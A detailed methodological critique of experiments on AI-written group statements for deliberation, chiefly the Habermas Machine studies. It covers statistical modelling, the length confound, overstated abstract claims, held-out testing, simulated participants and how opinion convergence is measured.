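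A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating both an average and the variation around it. The average, called the fixed effect, is the advantage of a machine-written statement over a human one. The variation, called the random effects, is how far particular people, groups or questions depart from that average. If all the groups give similar results, the model treats the choices as nearly independent pieces of evidence. If some groups strongly favour the machine and others strongly favour their human mediator, the number of groups matters more than the number of choices, and the interval widens. Tessler and colleagues included as much of this variation in their model as their data would support.

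The interval extends about four points either side of the estimate, roughly as wide as 600 independent choices would have given. Because the judgements overlapped, the experiment provided less than half the evidence that its number of choices suggests, but that was still enough to favour the AI mediator.

For the two rating scales, Tessler and colleagues used an ordinal version of the model. It uses only the order of the seven answers and does not assume that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The results are therefore odds ratios instead of differences in average rating.

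The model's estimate for the paired preference, 57.5 per cent, is slightly higher than the simple count of 56. The estimate describes a typical member of a typical group on a typical question, while the simple count averages over everybody. When people differ in how strongly they lean, that average tends to be closer to 50 per cent. If this explains the whole gap, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the differences were large enough that about two in five combinations of member and question would have leaned towards the human mediator.

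### From individual choices to group decisions

An assembly that has to adopt one text needs to know how often the machine's statement would win the group's vote. If each of five members independently had a 56 per cent chance of choosing the machine's statement, the chance of a majority for it would be

10 × 0.56³ × 0.44² + 5 × 0.56⁴ × 0.44 + 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.61.

The three terms are the probabilities of winning 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0. Voting would turn a 56–44 lead among individuals into a 61–39 lead among groups.

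The calculation assumes that group members choose independently, which they do not. Suppose that in half of the rounds the human mediator writes badly, so that each member has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the machine's statement, while in the other half each has only a 32 per cent chance. The machine's statement still receives 56 per cent of all choices, but it wins a majority in only about 57 per cent of rounds. When an issue divides the group, members are also likely to favour the same statement as others on their side and a different one from members on the opposite side.

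Without an assumption about independence, one can infer very little about the share of groups from the share of choices. An average of 56 per cent means 2.8 votes out of five. The machine could reach this by winning 5–0 in 27 per cent of rounds and losing 2–3 in the rest, or by winning 3–2 in 93 per cent of rounds and losing 0–5 in the rest. Both extremes are implausible but arithmetically possible, and an assembly would draw opposite conclusions from them. In the summary that precedes the article, Tessler and colleagues write that group members "consistently preferred" the machine's statements. A share of 56 per cent doesn't establish consistency, which would require a count of rounds won. They must have made such a count, because a human mediator earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred.

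The share of choices that favour AI statements can differ from the share of participants who prefer them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* gives the result as "More than 56% of participants preferred AI statements", but each participant chose up to four times. If a quarter of participants chose the AI statement in three rounds out of four and the rest chose it in two, AI statements would receive 56 per cent of choices, although three-quarters of participants had no overall preference.

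### Longer statements

The machine's statements averaged 125.9 words and the human mediators' 105, so the machine's were about a fifth longer. Length is a possible confounder because readers may take a longer text for a more thoughtful one and rate it higher, regardless of the skill being tested. The machine could have learned to write longer statements for this reason, since it trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. Tessler and colleagues expected this problem and used several pilot tests to refine how they got human mediators to write more. They ran further tests to check that the mediators complied, but a gap of about 21 words remained.

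They found that statement length affected the rankings, the endorsement ratings and the quality ratings. When they controlled for length, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than the human ones. In the main text they make this claim only for endorsement, not for quality or the paired preference, and they do not give the size of the remaining difference. The figures of 56 per cent, 1.36 and 1.54 therefore include any advantage the machine gained from writing longer statements.

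Length alone could explain the endorsement result only if every ten extra words raised the odds of a higher rating by about 16 per cent. A 150-word statement would then have about twice the odds of a 100-word one. This seems a large effect for short paragraphs on familiar topics, so some of the difference plausibly remained after the control. But if ten extra words raised the odds by only 5 per cent, length would still account for about a third of the machine's lead in endorsement.

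To control for length, researchers include it in the statistical model, estimate how ratings change as statements get longer, and compare the two mediators as if their statements were equally long. This works only if the model describes the effect of length correctly. Going from 60 to 80 words may raise a statement's ratings while going from 160 to 180 lowers them, which a linear model would miss. Extra length may also affect ratings of human and AI statements differently. And both mediators must have written some statements of similar length, because otherwise there is no data for a direct comparison.

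*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for judging the quality of texts, shows how badly this last condition can fail. In 99.3 per cent of comparisons, the longer text was also the one the researchers had designed to be better, so it was hardly possible to tell from the original judgements whether people preferred length or quality. The researchers then produced new pairs with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge them. They still could not isolate the effect of length, because longer texts may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to a word count may change its quality in other ways. The lengths of group statements probably overlap much more, since the average gap is only 21 words, but trimming or padding them would raise the same difficulty.

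Controlling for length is right if the machine's extra words are padding. But if it wrote more because it dealt with all five opinions while the human mediator dealt with three, the control removes part of a legitimate advantage. The uncontrolled result is more useful to someone who will use the statements as written, and the controlled one to someone who wants to know who writes the better compromise. Researchers can report both, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how receptive wording affects people's judgements of a reply, does for each of its main comparisons. In one of them, the difference in quality is 1.50 before the control and 1.51 after it, so length hardly mattered.

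### What outsiders thought of the statements

The 155 third-party raters judged the statements on nine aspects of quality. These raters had not written any of the opinions behind the statements, so they could not favor a statement for repeating what they wrote. Only the group members can say whether they accept a statement, so outside ratings cannot replace theirs.

| Aspect | Third-party result | P value |
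|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine better | 0.001 |
| Illogical | Machine less so | 0.022 |
| Expresses the writer's own opinion | Machine less so | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority's view | Machine better | 0.037 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No detectable difference | |
| Includes the minority's view | No detectable difference | |
| Polarising | No detectable difference | |

The result for clarity and informativeness is by far the strongest. Even if the mediators were equally good on all nine aspects tested, there would be up to about a 37 per cent chance that at least one difference would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction divides the threshold by nine, giving 0.0056, and only clarity and informativeness would pass. The other three advantages may be real, but a new experiment would be needed to confirm them. A text that is a fifth longer can also include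 more information, and Tessler and colleagues mention no control for length in these ratings.

The two mediators may have differed on fairness, the minority's view and polarisation even though no difference was detected. On the aspects with published figures, the standard error was between 0.10 and 0.14, and three of the four differences were below 0.3. A difference of 0.1 in either direction would probably have gone unnoticed.

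If the AI mediator does capture the majority's view better than human mediators, that could help explain why participants preferred its statements in paired comparisons, because the majority makes most of the choices. Those choices alone cannot show whether participants preferred the AI's statements for this reason or because the statements captured more common ground.

### Two claims that go beyond the results

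In the summary that precedes the article, Tessler and colleagues write that external judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness". But there was no significant difference when third-party raters judged whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly. The claim may refer to the raters' impression that the human mediators' statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. Keeping one's own opinion out is a kind of fairness, and the abstract's word "unbiased" describes it reasonably well. It is still different from summarising everyone fairly, because a mediator with no opinion could leave out the views of half the group.

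Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that "Participants (N = 5734) preferred AI-generated statements to those written by human mediators", but only 439 people took part in that comparison, about one in 13 of the total, and 75 of them were the mediators. The evaluation experiments had 2,673 participants altogether, so the figure of 5,734 presumably includes people who supplied training data. The same sentence reads as if these participants also rated the statements "more informative, clear, and unbiased", although the article reports those judgements for the 155 third-party raters.

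Neither claim changes the result, but readers who rely on the abstract and summary will overestimate it. Some later authors have repeated the claims. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports that the machine's statements scored higher for fairness and that the study used a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. In fact, only the 200 people recruited for the virtual citizens' assembly, a separate experiment without human mediators, were a demographically representative sample. Sharoff's version makes the comparison with human mediators look larger and more representative than it was.

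### A procedure for reporting endorsement

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by reporting endorsement in four steps.

1. Before collecting data, register one main outcome and the analysis that will test it. If the mediator's job is to produce a text that the group will adopt, the natural choice is the group's vote between the two statements, with endorsement and quality as secondary outcomes. Tessler and colleagues did preregister their sample sizes, exclusion rules and primary analyses. Naming a single main outcome also prevents the kind of choice that the voting-age example allows.
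2. Report how many group votes each mediator won and by what margins, alongside the share of individual choices. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* does something similar by counting how often at least two of the three members preferred the same condition. Groups with an even number of members need a rule for ties.
3. Report the lowest endorsement rating in each group, averaged over groups, and the share of groups in which at least one member disagreed with the statement. In the voting-age example, the lowest ratings are 1 and 5, a contrast that the averages of 5.0 and 5.2 conceal. Larger groups are more likely to contain someone who dislikes any given text, so this comparison needs groups of the same size.
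4. Repeat the comparison with statements of equal length. Because the machine drafts within seconds, it can wait for the human mediator to finish and then write to within a few words of the same total. Half of the groups could see these matched statements and the other half the machine's usual ones. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the lead depends on length, without relying on a statistical model to remove it.

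## Testing on new people, new questions and withheld opinions

The Habermas Machine was trained on ratings from one set of people, and a different set rated its statements in the evaluation. If the same people had done both, high endorsement might only mean that the system had learned what they liked to read. Researchers call a test "held-out" when they have withheld some of its material from the system. The withheld material varies between tests, and withholding each kind guards against a different mistake.

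| What the system has not seen | The mistake this guards against |
|---|---|
| The participants: nobody in the test supplied training data | The system has learned the tastes of particular people |
| The topic: no training question came from the same subject area | The system has learned stock compromises for familiar subjects |
| Some members' opinions: the system writes for five people but reads only three or four opinions | The system writes pleasant statements that would suit almost any group |
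| The judges' opinions: outsiders say whether the statement speaks for them | The statement suits the contributors but not the population they stand for |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a system that writes that everyone's needs deserve respect would do well with new participants and on new topics, because hardly anyone could object to that statement. But it would fail the test of withheld opinions, because the members whose opinions were withheld would like the statement just as much as the others.

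### The 2022 experiments

Bakker et al. held back participants, topics and opinions when they tested the system that preceded the Habermas Machine. They wrote 152 questions by hand, had Chinchilla generate more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to attract extreme or discriminatory answers, which left 2,922. A clustering algorithm grouped these by meaning into 110 topics, one of which consisted of 25 questions about food taxes. The researchers set aside 302 questions by removing whole topics from the training data, and another 300 from topics that stayed in it. They also recruited new participants for every session.

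Both the 2022 and the 2024 studies used questions about national issues. The language model's original training text surely covered the withheld topics, such as speed limits and railways, which were left out only of its later training in writing group statements. A neighbourhood's quarrel over a bus stop would be a harder test, because the model could not have learned the usual arguments about it beforehand.

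In the main comparison, 530 people in groups of five discussed questions on familiar topics, and 267 people in groups of four discussed questions on new topics. Each group rated two statements from each of four systems. The full system used a fine-tuned model to write 16 drafts and picked the one with the highest predicted approval. The second system used the same model but wrote only one draft. The other two used Chinchilla without fine-tuning, one with three worked examples in its prompt and the other with none.

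Groups preferred the full system's statements to those of either prompted model more than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers averaged the members' agreement ratings for each system, counted the system with the higher average as the winner and excluded ties. This figure is therefore a share of groups, while the 56 per cent in the 2024 comparison with human mediators is a share of individual choices, so the two should not be compared directly. The full system also won when the researchers compared only the lowest rating in each group, so it did not win by pleasing most members at the expense of one.

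Its lead over the other systems was about as large on new topics as on familiar ones. The results were slightly less reassuring in the comparison with human-written opinions, which involved 375 other people.

| Comparison with the other members' opinions | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the system's statements preferred to the average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best of the system's statements preferred to the best opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

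Performance fell from 65 to 59.5 per cent on new topics, which Bakker et al. describe as no apparent loss. Judging by the published intervals, chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in 25. This is weak evidence of a loss, because it is one comparison among several, but the drop is too large to count as evidence that there was none.

### Leaving out members without telling them

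In one test, the researchers gave the system only three or four of the five group members' opinions for some statements, without telling anyone. All five members then rated each of these statements, so members whose opinions had been included and those whose opinions had been withheld judged the same text.

Members whose opinions the system had not received agreed with the statement less than contributors did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups rated its quality almost the same, with a difference of 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.25). The system must have been using the particular opinions it received, because statements that were merely well written and inoffensive would have produced no gap in agreement.

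The half-point gap is an average that includes many cases in which leaving someone out should make no difference. In about half of the rounds, all the members started on the same side of the issue. In divided groups, an excluded member often has an ally whose opinion the system did receive. If exclusion mattered only in the divided rounds, the gap there would be nearly a full point.

A larger gap isn't necessarily better, since a mediator that just strung together the opinions it received would probably produce a large one. A small gap could come from an empty statement, or from a thoughtful one that anticipated what the missing members would say. The test can show that a statement depends on the group's opinions, but not that it combines them well.

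Neither study ran this test on human mediators, although it would be easy to do. A novice who skims five paragraphs and writes down a reasonable view of the issue might produce a smaller gap than the machine. That result would suggest that human mediators trail the machine in endorsement partly because they read carelessly, which more time might fix.

### Removing parts of the system

Researchers test which parts of a system matter by running it with one part missing and measuring how far the ratings fall, which is called ablation. The four systems in the 2022 experiment allow this kind of comparison. If Bakker et al.'s coefficients are on the usual scale for such models, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49 per cent over the prompt with examples, and choosing among 16 drafts raised them by a further 13 per cent. Adding examples to the prompt made no detectable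 difference.

The researchers combined the members' predicted approval using rules that favour the highest average and rules that protect the least satisfied member, and found no reliable difference between them in either the average or the lowest rating. Perhaps most of the 16 drafts were so alike that every rule led to much the same statement.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise for the Habermas Machine, removing the personalised reward model and the fine-tuning. They report the figures only in the article's supplement. In their later essay, they say the simulated election contributed most, whereas in 2022 the fine-tuning had contributed more. The later reward model may have been better because it learned from more people's rankings. The contribution of choosing among drafts seems to vary between systems, so researchers need to measure it for each one.

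The same experiments tested new topics. The researchers sorted their questions into 105 topics and kept 12 out of fine-tuning. Three cohorts, totalling 1,692 people in 349 groups, completed 1,047 deliberation rounds. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 68 per cent of final choices in the first cohort, 64 per cent in the second and 66 per cent in the third. The third cohort was probably the one with the new topics, because the title of its preregistration mentions out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on unfamiliar material. If so, the critique round worked as well on new topics as on familiar ones. But this result compares the machine's revised statements with its own first ones, so it doesn't show that the machine's lead over human mediators would hold on new topics.

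### Hiding the criticisms from the machine

Effort justification, the tendency to value something more after working for it, might also explain the preference for revised statements. In the classic experiment, from 1959, people liked a group more after a harsh initiation. Members of a deliberating group have written criticisms by the time they see the revised statement, and might prefer it because they want their work to have been worthwhile. They might also prefer it because they see it last.

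Tessler and colleagues tested this with 245 new people in 50 groups. All of them wrote criticisms as usual. They then ranked statements the machine had written after receiving their criticisms together with statements it had written without them. Because members had made the same effort before seeing either kind, that effort could not explain a preference. They ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, and the difference remained after controlling for length (z = 2.8, or about one chance in 200 if the criticisms made no difference).

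The criticisms improved the statements, but the experiment doesn't rule out that effort contributed to the 64 to 68 per cent preference. If the published coefficient of 0.34 is in log-odds, like those in the study's other ranking models, it corresponds to a preference of about 58 per cent. The gap between this and the higher figures might reflect effort justification, the order in which members saw the statements, or the difference between the two tasks. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how much a critique round adds.

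In this experiment, as when they leave out members' opinions, the researchers withhold information from the system without changing what the participants do. The experiment would also work with human mediators. Half of them could revise their statements after reading the criticisms and the other half without seeing them, which would separate skill in using criticism from the benefit of a second attempt.

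### Asking outsiders whether a statement speaks for them

An assembly of 100 people often has to speak for a whole country, so it also matters whether people who took no part see their own views in the result. The third-party raters in the 2024 study judged how well the statements were written and how they treated the group's opinions, not whether the statements matched the raters' own views.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, directly tested how well statements represent people's views, using a system that writes several statements instead of one. In a pilot added to a later version of the paper, 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion, and the system used their answers to write five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. A new sample of 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their own view, on a seven-step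 scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". They also rated five statements that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the answers.

The researchers matched each member of the fresh sample to one of the five statements, with 20 people per statement, in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. After this matching, 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. For the five statements from the single request, the number was 78, so most of the result did not depend on the more elaborate system. (An earlier pilot, about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, produced a figure of 93 out of 100, but with differently worded answers.)

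Matching people to statements by their own ratings makes the 84 look more impressive than it is. Suppose that people had answered completely at random, with all seven steps equally likely. The chance that none of a person's five ratings reached "excellently" would be

(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.19,

so about 81 per cent of people would still have had at least one statement that apparently represented them excellently or better. The participants were clearly not answering at random, since GPT-4o could predict the first sample's ratings quite well from their other answers. But any carelessness or passing mood in the ratings inflates the figure. Researchers could avoid this by matching people to statements on the basis of their written views and asking for the rating afterwards.

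The ratings before matching are closer to those a single group statement would receive. Across all ten statements, people's ratings averaged 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, between "moderately" and "well". On an issue like abortion, outsiders may feel well represented only if the system can offer different statements to people who disagree.

Fish and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, balanced justified representation. With five statements and 100 people, the criterion fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their own assigned statements below it. The researchers looked for such a group by offering the statements in each set as alternatives to those in the other. The largest group they found had five people for their own system's statements and nine for GPT-4o's, both well below 20, though a statement they didn't test might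 have drawn a larger group.

### Simulated participants

Recruiting people for every test is slow, so many researchers now ask language models to predict how people would respond. Fish and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to predict the ratings of their first 100 participants, who never saw the statements based on their answers. The average predicted rating of three generated statements was higher than that of three statements by other participants 87 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure in the 2022 study was 78 per cent, based on ratings from people.

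The researchers checked the predictions against real ratings of five example statements. GPT-4o was wrong by 0.93 points on average on the seven-step scale, and when two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher in 87 per cent of cases. Most of its mistakes came when the ratings were only a step apart. A mediator that chooses among similar drafts faces mainly these close cases, so it would be less accurate. GPT-4o also had a lot of information about each participant. Participants had spent a median of 26 minutes writing, and had rated four other statements and explained why, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group each write one paragraph.

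Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that these systems use language models both to write the statements and to predict how people would rate them. When the same model also does the evaluation, it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, report that their improved system outperformed four alternatives on drug reviews and on an online deliberation. GPT-4o both wrote the statements and predicted users' satisfaction, so the result still needs to be confirmed with people.

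Predicting the behaviour of a group is harder than predicting one person's rating. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 real group discussions with simulated members. The groups had worked on the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. Each simulated member started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. Shao then counted how many groups ended with everyone giving the same answer.

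The figure for the human groups depended heavily on how Shao counted.

| Whose answers count | Human groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice, including silent members | 100 | 24.0% |
| Every member's, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |

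About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything. If four members of a group agree on an answer, but the fifth chose a different one at the start and then stopped taking part, the group has reached full consensus only if inactive members are left out of the count. The simulated members almost never stayed silent, so the lowest figure for human consensus makes the difference between people and models look larger than it is.

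The difference was large even after adjustment. In the comparison limited to the 45 groups where every person had posted, simulated groups reached consensus 85.2 per cent of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode, 34 and 44 percentage points above the human rate. The comparison based on submitted answers gave almost the same gaps. Shao adopted both adjusted comparisons after seeing the results. The preregistered comparison, which used the human rate of 24 per cent, showed gaps of 62 and 72 points.

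The simulated groups often agreed on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, almost every group in the reasoning mode still reached consensus, but 74 per cent of all groups chose the wrong cards.

If a researcher tested mediators on groups like these, nearly everyone would agree in the end, whichever mediator they had. But unlike logic puzzles, the questions that mediators deal with usually have no right answer. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the simulated members changed their opinions less than the real ones did. The sample was only five groups and 20 people, but the result hints that the error may change direction with the subject. If so, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

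An error that affected both mediators equally would cancel out in a comparison between them, but it is risky to assume that errors are equal when one mediator is a language model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that 18 models and a number of human readers picked out of texts. A typical pair of models agreed more than twice as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed more than four times as much. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which two readers agree with each other. If judgements of group statements follow the same pattern, five model judges from five companies would provide much less evidence than five people, and might all favour machine-written text in a way that people don't.

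Models do better at narrower tasks. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a model and four people labelled 40 statements by which side of an issue they were on. The researchers left out each person in turn and checked whether that person's label or the model's was closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 cases, the person was closer in 10, and they tied in 114. A model could therefore save researchers work by sorting opinions into sides before an experiment. Deciding whether a compromise is acceptable is a different task, because the answer depends on who is asked.

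Researchers can also train a model judge on human ratings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this for summaries of public deliberations, citing evidence that untrained model judges are unstable and biased. A trained judge needs the same held-out tests as a mediator, since it may learn its raters' tastes or fail on new topics. It seems most useful for discarding weak versions of a system before people compare the best ones.

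### Tests with newer models

Bakker et al. reported in 2022 that a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters outperformed prompted models with 70 billion. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues found evidence that the Habermas Machine, built on Chinchilla, did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent Google model. They concluded that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the results further. These findings were a good argument for fine-tuning at the time, but they are weak evidence about models released since, which are much better at following instructions.

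The newer comparisons of statement-writing systems rely mostly on automatic scores. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) built a version of the Habermas Machine's procedure on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. It scored the statements by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability, emphasizing the score for the worst-served member. Lower scores are better, and more drafts did not clearly help. The score was 15.54 with one draft, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50. A simpler method of picking the best draft did better throughout. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that choosing among drafts explains the Habermas Machine's lead, because people may not endorse a statement to which a model assigns high probability.

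People did rate newer models in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, where the models guided live discussions. Average satisfaction was 4.3 with both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.4 with Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model hardly affected it. The choice may matter more when the model writes the text that everyone votes on.

No published study appears to have asked group members to compare statements from a current leading model with those of the Habermas Machine or a human mediator. A small change to the 2024 design would allow this comparison. Members would rank three statements in each round instead of two, with the third written by a current model given the five opinions and a short instruction. If the current model matched the Habermas Machine, organisers could do without the special training.

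## Measuring whether opinions converge, and what convergence shows

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds about the issue. To find out whether minds had changed, Tessler and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high", immediately before the first deliberation round and immediately after the last. These ratings concern the issue itself, not the group statement. From them the researchers calculated a group agreement index, which is the gap in percentage points between the share of members who agree with the position and the share who disagree:

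index = 100 × |members who agree − members who disagree| / all members.

A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Members who answer "neutral" count towards the total but belong to neither side, so four members who agree and one who is neutral score 80, and a 2–2 split with one neutral member scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which side is larger, so a group that goes from 3–2 in favour to 4–1 against rises by 40 points, just like one that goes to 4–1 in favour.

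### What the index leaves out

The index treats "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer. The table shows how much this can matter, using invented ratings from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Ratings before | Ratings after | Index | Distance between the two furthest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 20 → 20 | 6 → 2 |
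| 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 20 → 60 | 2 → 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 20 → 60 | 2 → 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 2 |

The members of the first group start out sharply divided and end up close to the middle. The index doesn't change, although most people would call this convergence. In the second group, one mild opponent becomes a mild supporter and the index triples. It also triples in the third group, where the two opponents become undecided and nobody joins the majority. The fourth group starts unanimous and grows more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. The index can't show this change because it is already at its maximum.

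Members can also take the same side for incompatible reasons. One person may think taxes are too high because the state does too much, another because the burden falls on the wrong people. They would count as agreeing about taxes but would disagree about how to write a budget.

The index is easy to interpret, and it suits decisions that a group will make by voting yes or no. But a study that reports it should also report a measure of distance, such as the one in the last column.

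### Why the comparison needs a control group

People often give a different answer when they see the same question again. They may have been undecided, or have clicked on the wrong option the first time. Suppose that one randomly chosen member of a 3–2 group switches sides for no good reason. There are three chances in five that this person comes from the majority, in which case the split becomes 2–3 and the index stays at 20. There are two chances in five that the person comes from the minority, and then the split becomes 4–1 and the index rises by 40. The average change is

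3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 40 = +16 points.

In a 4–1 group, the same random switch usually breaks up the majority:

4/5 × (−40) + 1/5 × 40 = −24 points.

In a unanimous group, it always lowers agreement by 40 points. Researchers who recruit only narrowly divided groups may therefore find convergence without any mediation, while those who recruit mostly united groups may find divergence.

For the 2024 study, this calculation helps the researchers' case. In the first of the three main cohorts, 22.8 per cent of groups were unanimous at the start. In divided groups the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average, which means that roughly 55 per cent of them split 4–1 and the rest 3–2, if one ignores neutral answers. One random switch in every group would have lowered the average index by about 14 points. Random switching therefore can't explain a rise, and it may have hidden some real convergence.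 (The true effect of such switching was probably much smaller. First answers contain mistakes as well, and mistakes that are equally common before and after tend to cancel out over a whole sample.)

Studies also need a control group to account for opinion changes that are not random. Participants spend an hour thinking about three questions and writing down their reasons, which might moderate their opinions even if they never saw anyone else's. They may also guess from the repeated "group statements" that the researchers hope for agreement.

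### What happened to opinions

The index rose in all three main cohorts, by about 8 points on average. It did not rise in a separate cohort of 372 people in 75 groups who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors and test statistics.

| Participants | Change in index | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
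| Main cohort 1 | +8.6 | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| Main cohort 2 | +9.3 | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Main cohort 3 | +5.9 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Opinion exposure only | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 |

An average rise of 8 points is a small shift in terms of people. The index rises by 40 when a member of the minority joins the majority, so a rise of 8 amounts to a net of one such switch every five rounds, or one person in 25.

The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two. If all the additional unanimous groups had begun with a single dissenter, they would account for about 6 of the 8.6 points of convergence measured in that cohort. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the majority. Whether that is welcome depends on why they did so. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never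 felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This counts against the most worrying explanation, though people don't always notice pressure or admit to it.

The published charts sensibly include only rounds in which all five members answered both times. Otherwise, if a group's only dissenter had dropped out partway, the group would have appeared to become unanimous even though nobody had changed their mind.

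Participants' own accounts roughly match the index. In the survey after each round, they said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent of cases, had not changed in 60.3 per cent and had moved in some other way in 4.6 per cent. Asked which text best expressed their current perspective, they chose the final group statement over their own written opinion in 66.6 per cent of cases. These figures imply that in at least 27 per cent of cases, the same person reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text. Mediation had presumably given these people a better expression of what they already thought, which is a benefit distinct from convergence.

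Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their final positions reflected the positions others in the group had started with. They take this to suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift. This is plausible, but the study did not assign participants to endorse a statement strongly or weakly. People who are easy to persuade would be likely both to endorse the statement and to move, and some participants may have endorsed it because they had already moved.

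All of these results describe opinions within minutes of the last round. None of the main experiments included a follow-up a month later to see whether the convergence had lasted.

### What else differed in the control cohort

The opinion-exposure cohort is the study's main evidence that mediation caused the convergence. If learning what others thought were enough to bring people closer, the 372 people in this cohort should have moved closer too. The researchers tested the difference directly and found that chance alone would produce one this large about six times in a thousand. Their coefficient of −0.038 looks too small for an 8-point gap, but it would fit if they coded the two conditions as +1 and −1, a common practice. The gap would then be about 7.6 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 13.

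However, the researchers recruited this cohort separately rather than randomly assigning people to it or the main cohorts. Its groups may have started with a different mix of opinion splits, and random switching affects the index differently depending on a group's starting split.

The control cohort's task also differed in more ways than the absence of a mediator. It had no critique round and involved less reading. Control participants read four 65-word opinions, or 260 words, while participants in the main cohorts read four initial and four revised statements. Those would total about 1,000 words if each was as long as the machine's statements in the human-mediator experiment. Only the main cohorts saw a text presented as their group's view. Readers could infer from such a text where the others stood, and perhaps where they themselves ought to stand, however good or bad it was as a compromise.

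Tessler and colleagues did not test live discussion without a mediator, which might have produced more convergence than the AI mediator did, or driven people further apart. In the summary that precedes their article, they write that convergence did not occur when participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which could give the impression that the AI mediator was compared with a conversation and did better. The control participants could not answer one another, ask questions or defend what they had written.

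A stronger test would randomly assign groups to conditions that differ in one respect at a time. One set of groups could read the machine's statement about their own opinions. Another could read a statement the machine had written for a different group on the same question. All participants would be told beforehand that they might receive another group's statement. If the other group's statement changed opinions just as much, the effect would come from reading a well-written compromise rather than from having one's own group's views combined. A third set could read each other's opinions and then write criticisms of them, to match the time and effort the other conditions require.

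### Convergence when the human mediator won

The most important result for comparing mediators is that participants' views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues report this in a single sentence about their human-mediator experiment. They conclude that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than anything distinctive about the AI.

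The 8-point rise is still evidence that the procedure brings opinions closer together, but it does not show that a machine does this better than a person. An organiser might get the same convergence, more slowly, with a volunteer who can read five paragraphs and write a sixth. Headlines about AI reducing division omit this possibility, although the researchers raised it.

The finding also helps to interpret the control cohort, in which people only read one another's views and their opinions didn't shift. That cohort had no critique round, but neither did the human-mediator experiment, where opinions converged. The lack of a critique round therefore probably doesn't explain the control result. The group statement, or something that comes with it, is more likely to have caused the convergence.

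The evidence is weaker because the researchers did not design the experiment for this purpose. The analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, and the main text does not report the size of the effect. Since every member read both statements, the machine's losing statement may also have contributed to the effect.

Selecting rounds by their winner creates another difficulty. A human mediator probably won more often when the task was easy, because the members were already close or the compromise was obvious. In those rounds, opinions might have converged under any mediator. But they may also have converged less than in other rounds, since groups that were already united have little room to converge. To compare the two mediators fairly, researchers would have to include the rounds that each mediator lost.

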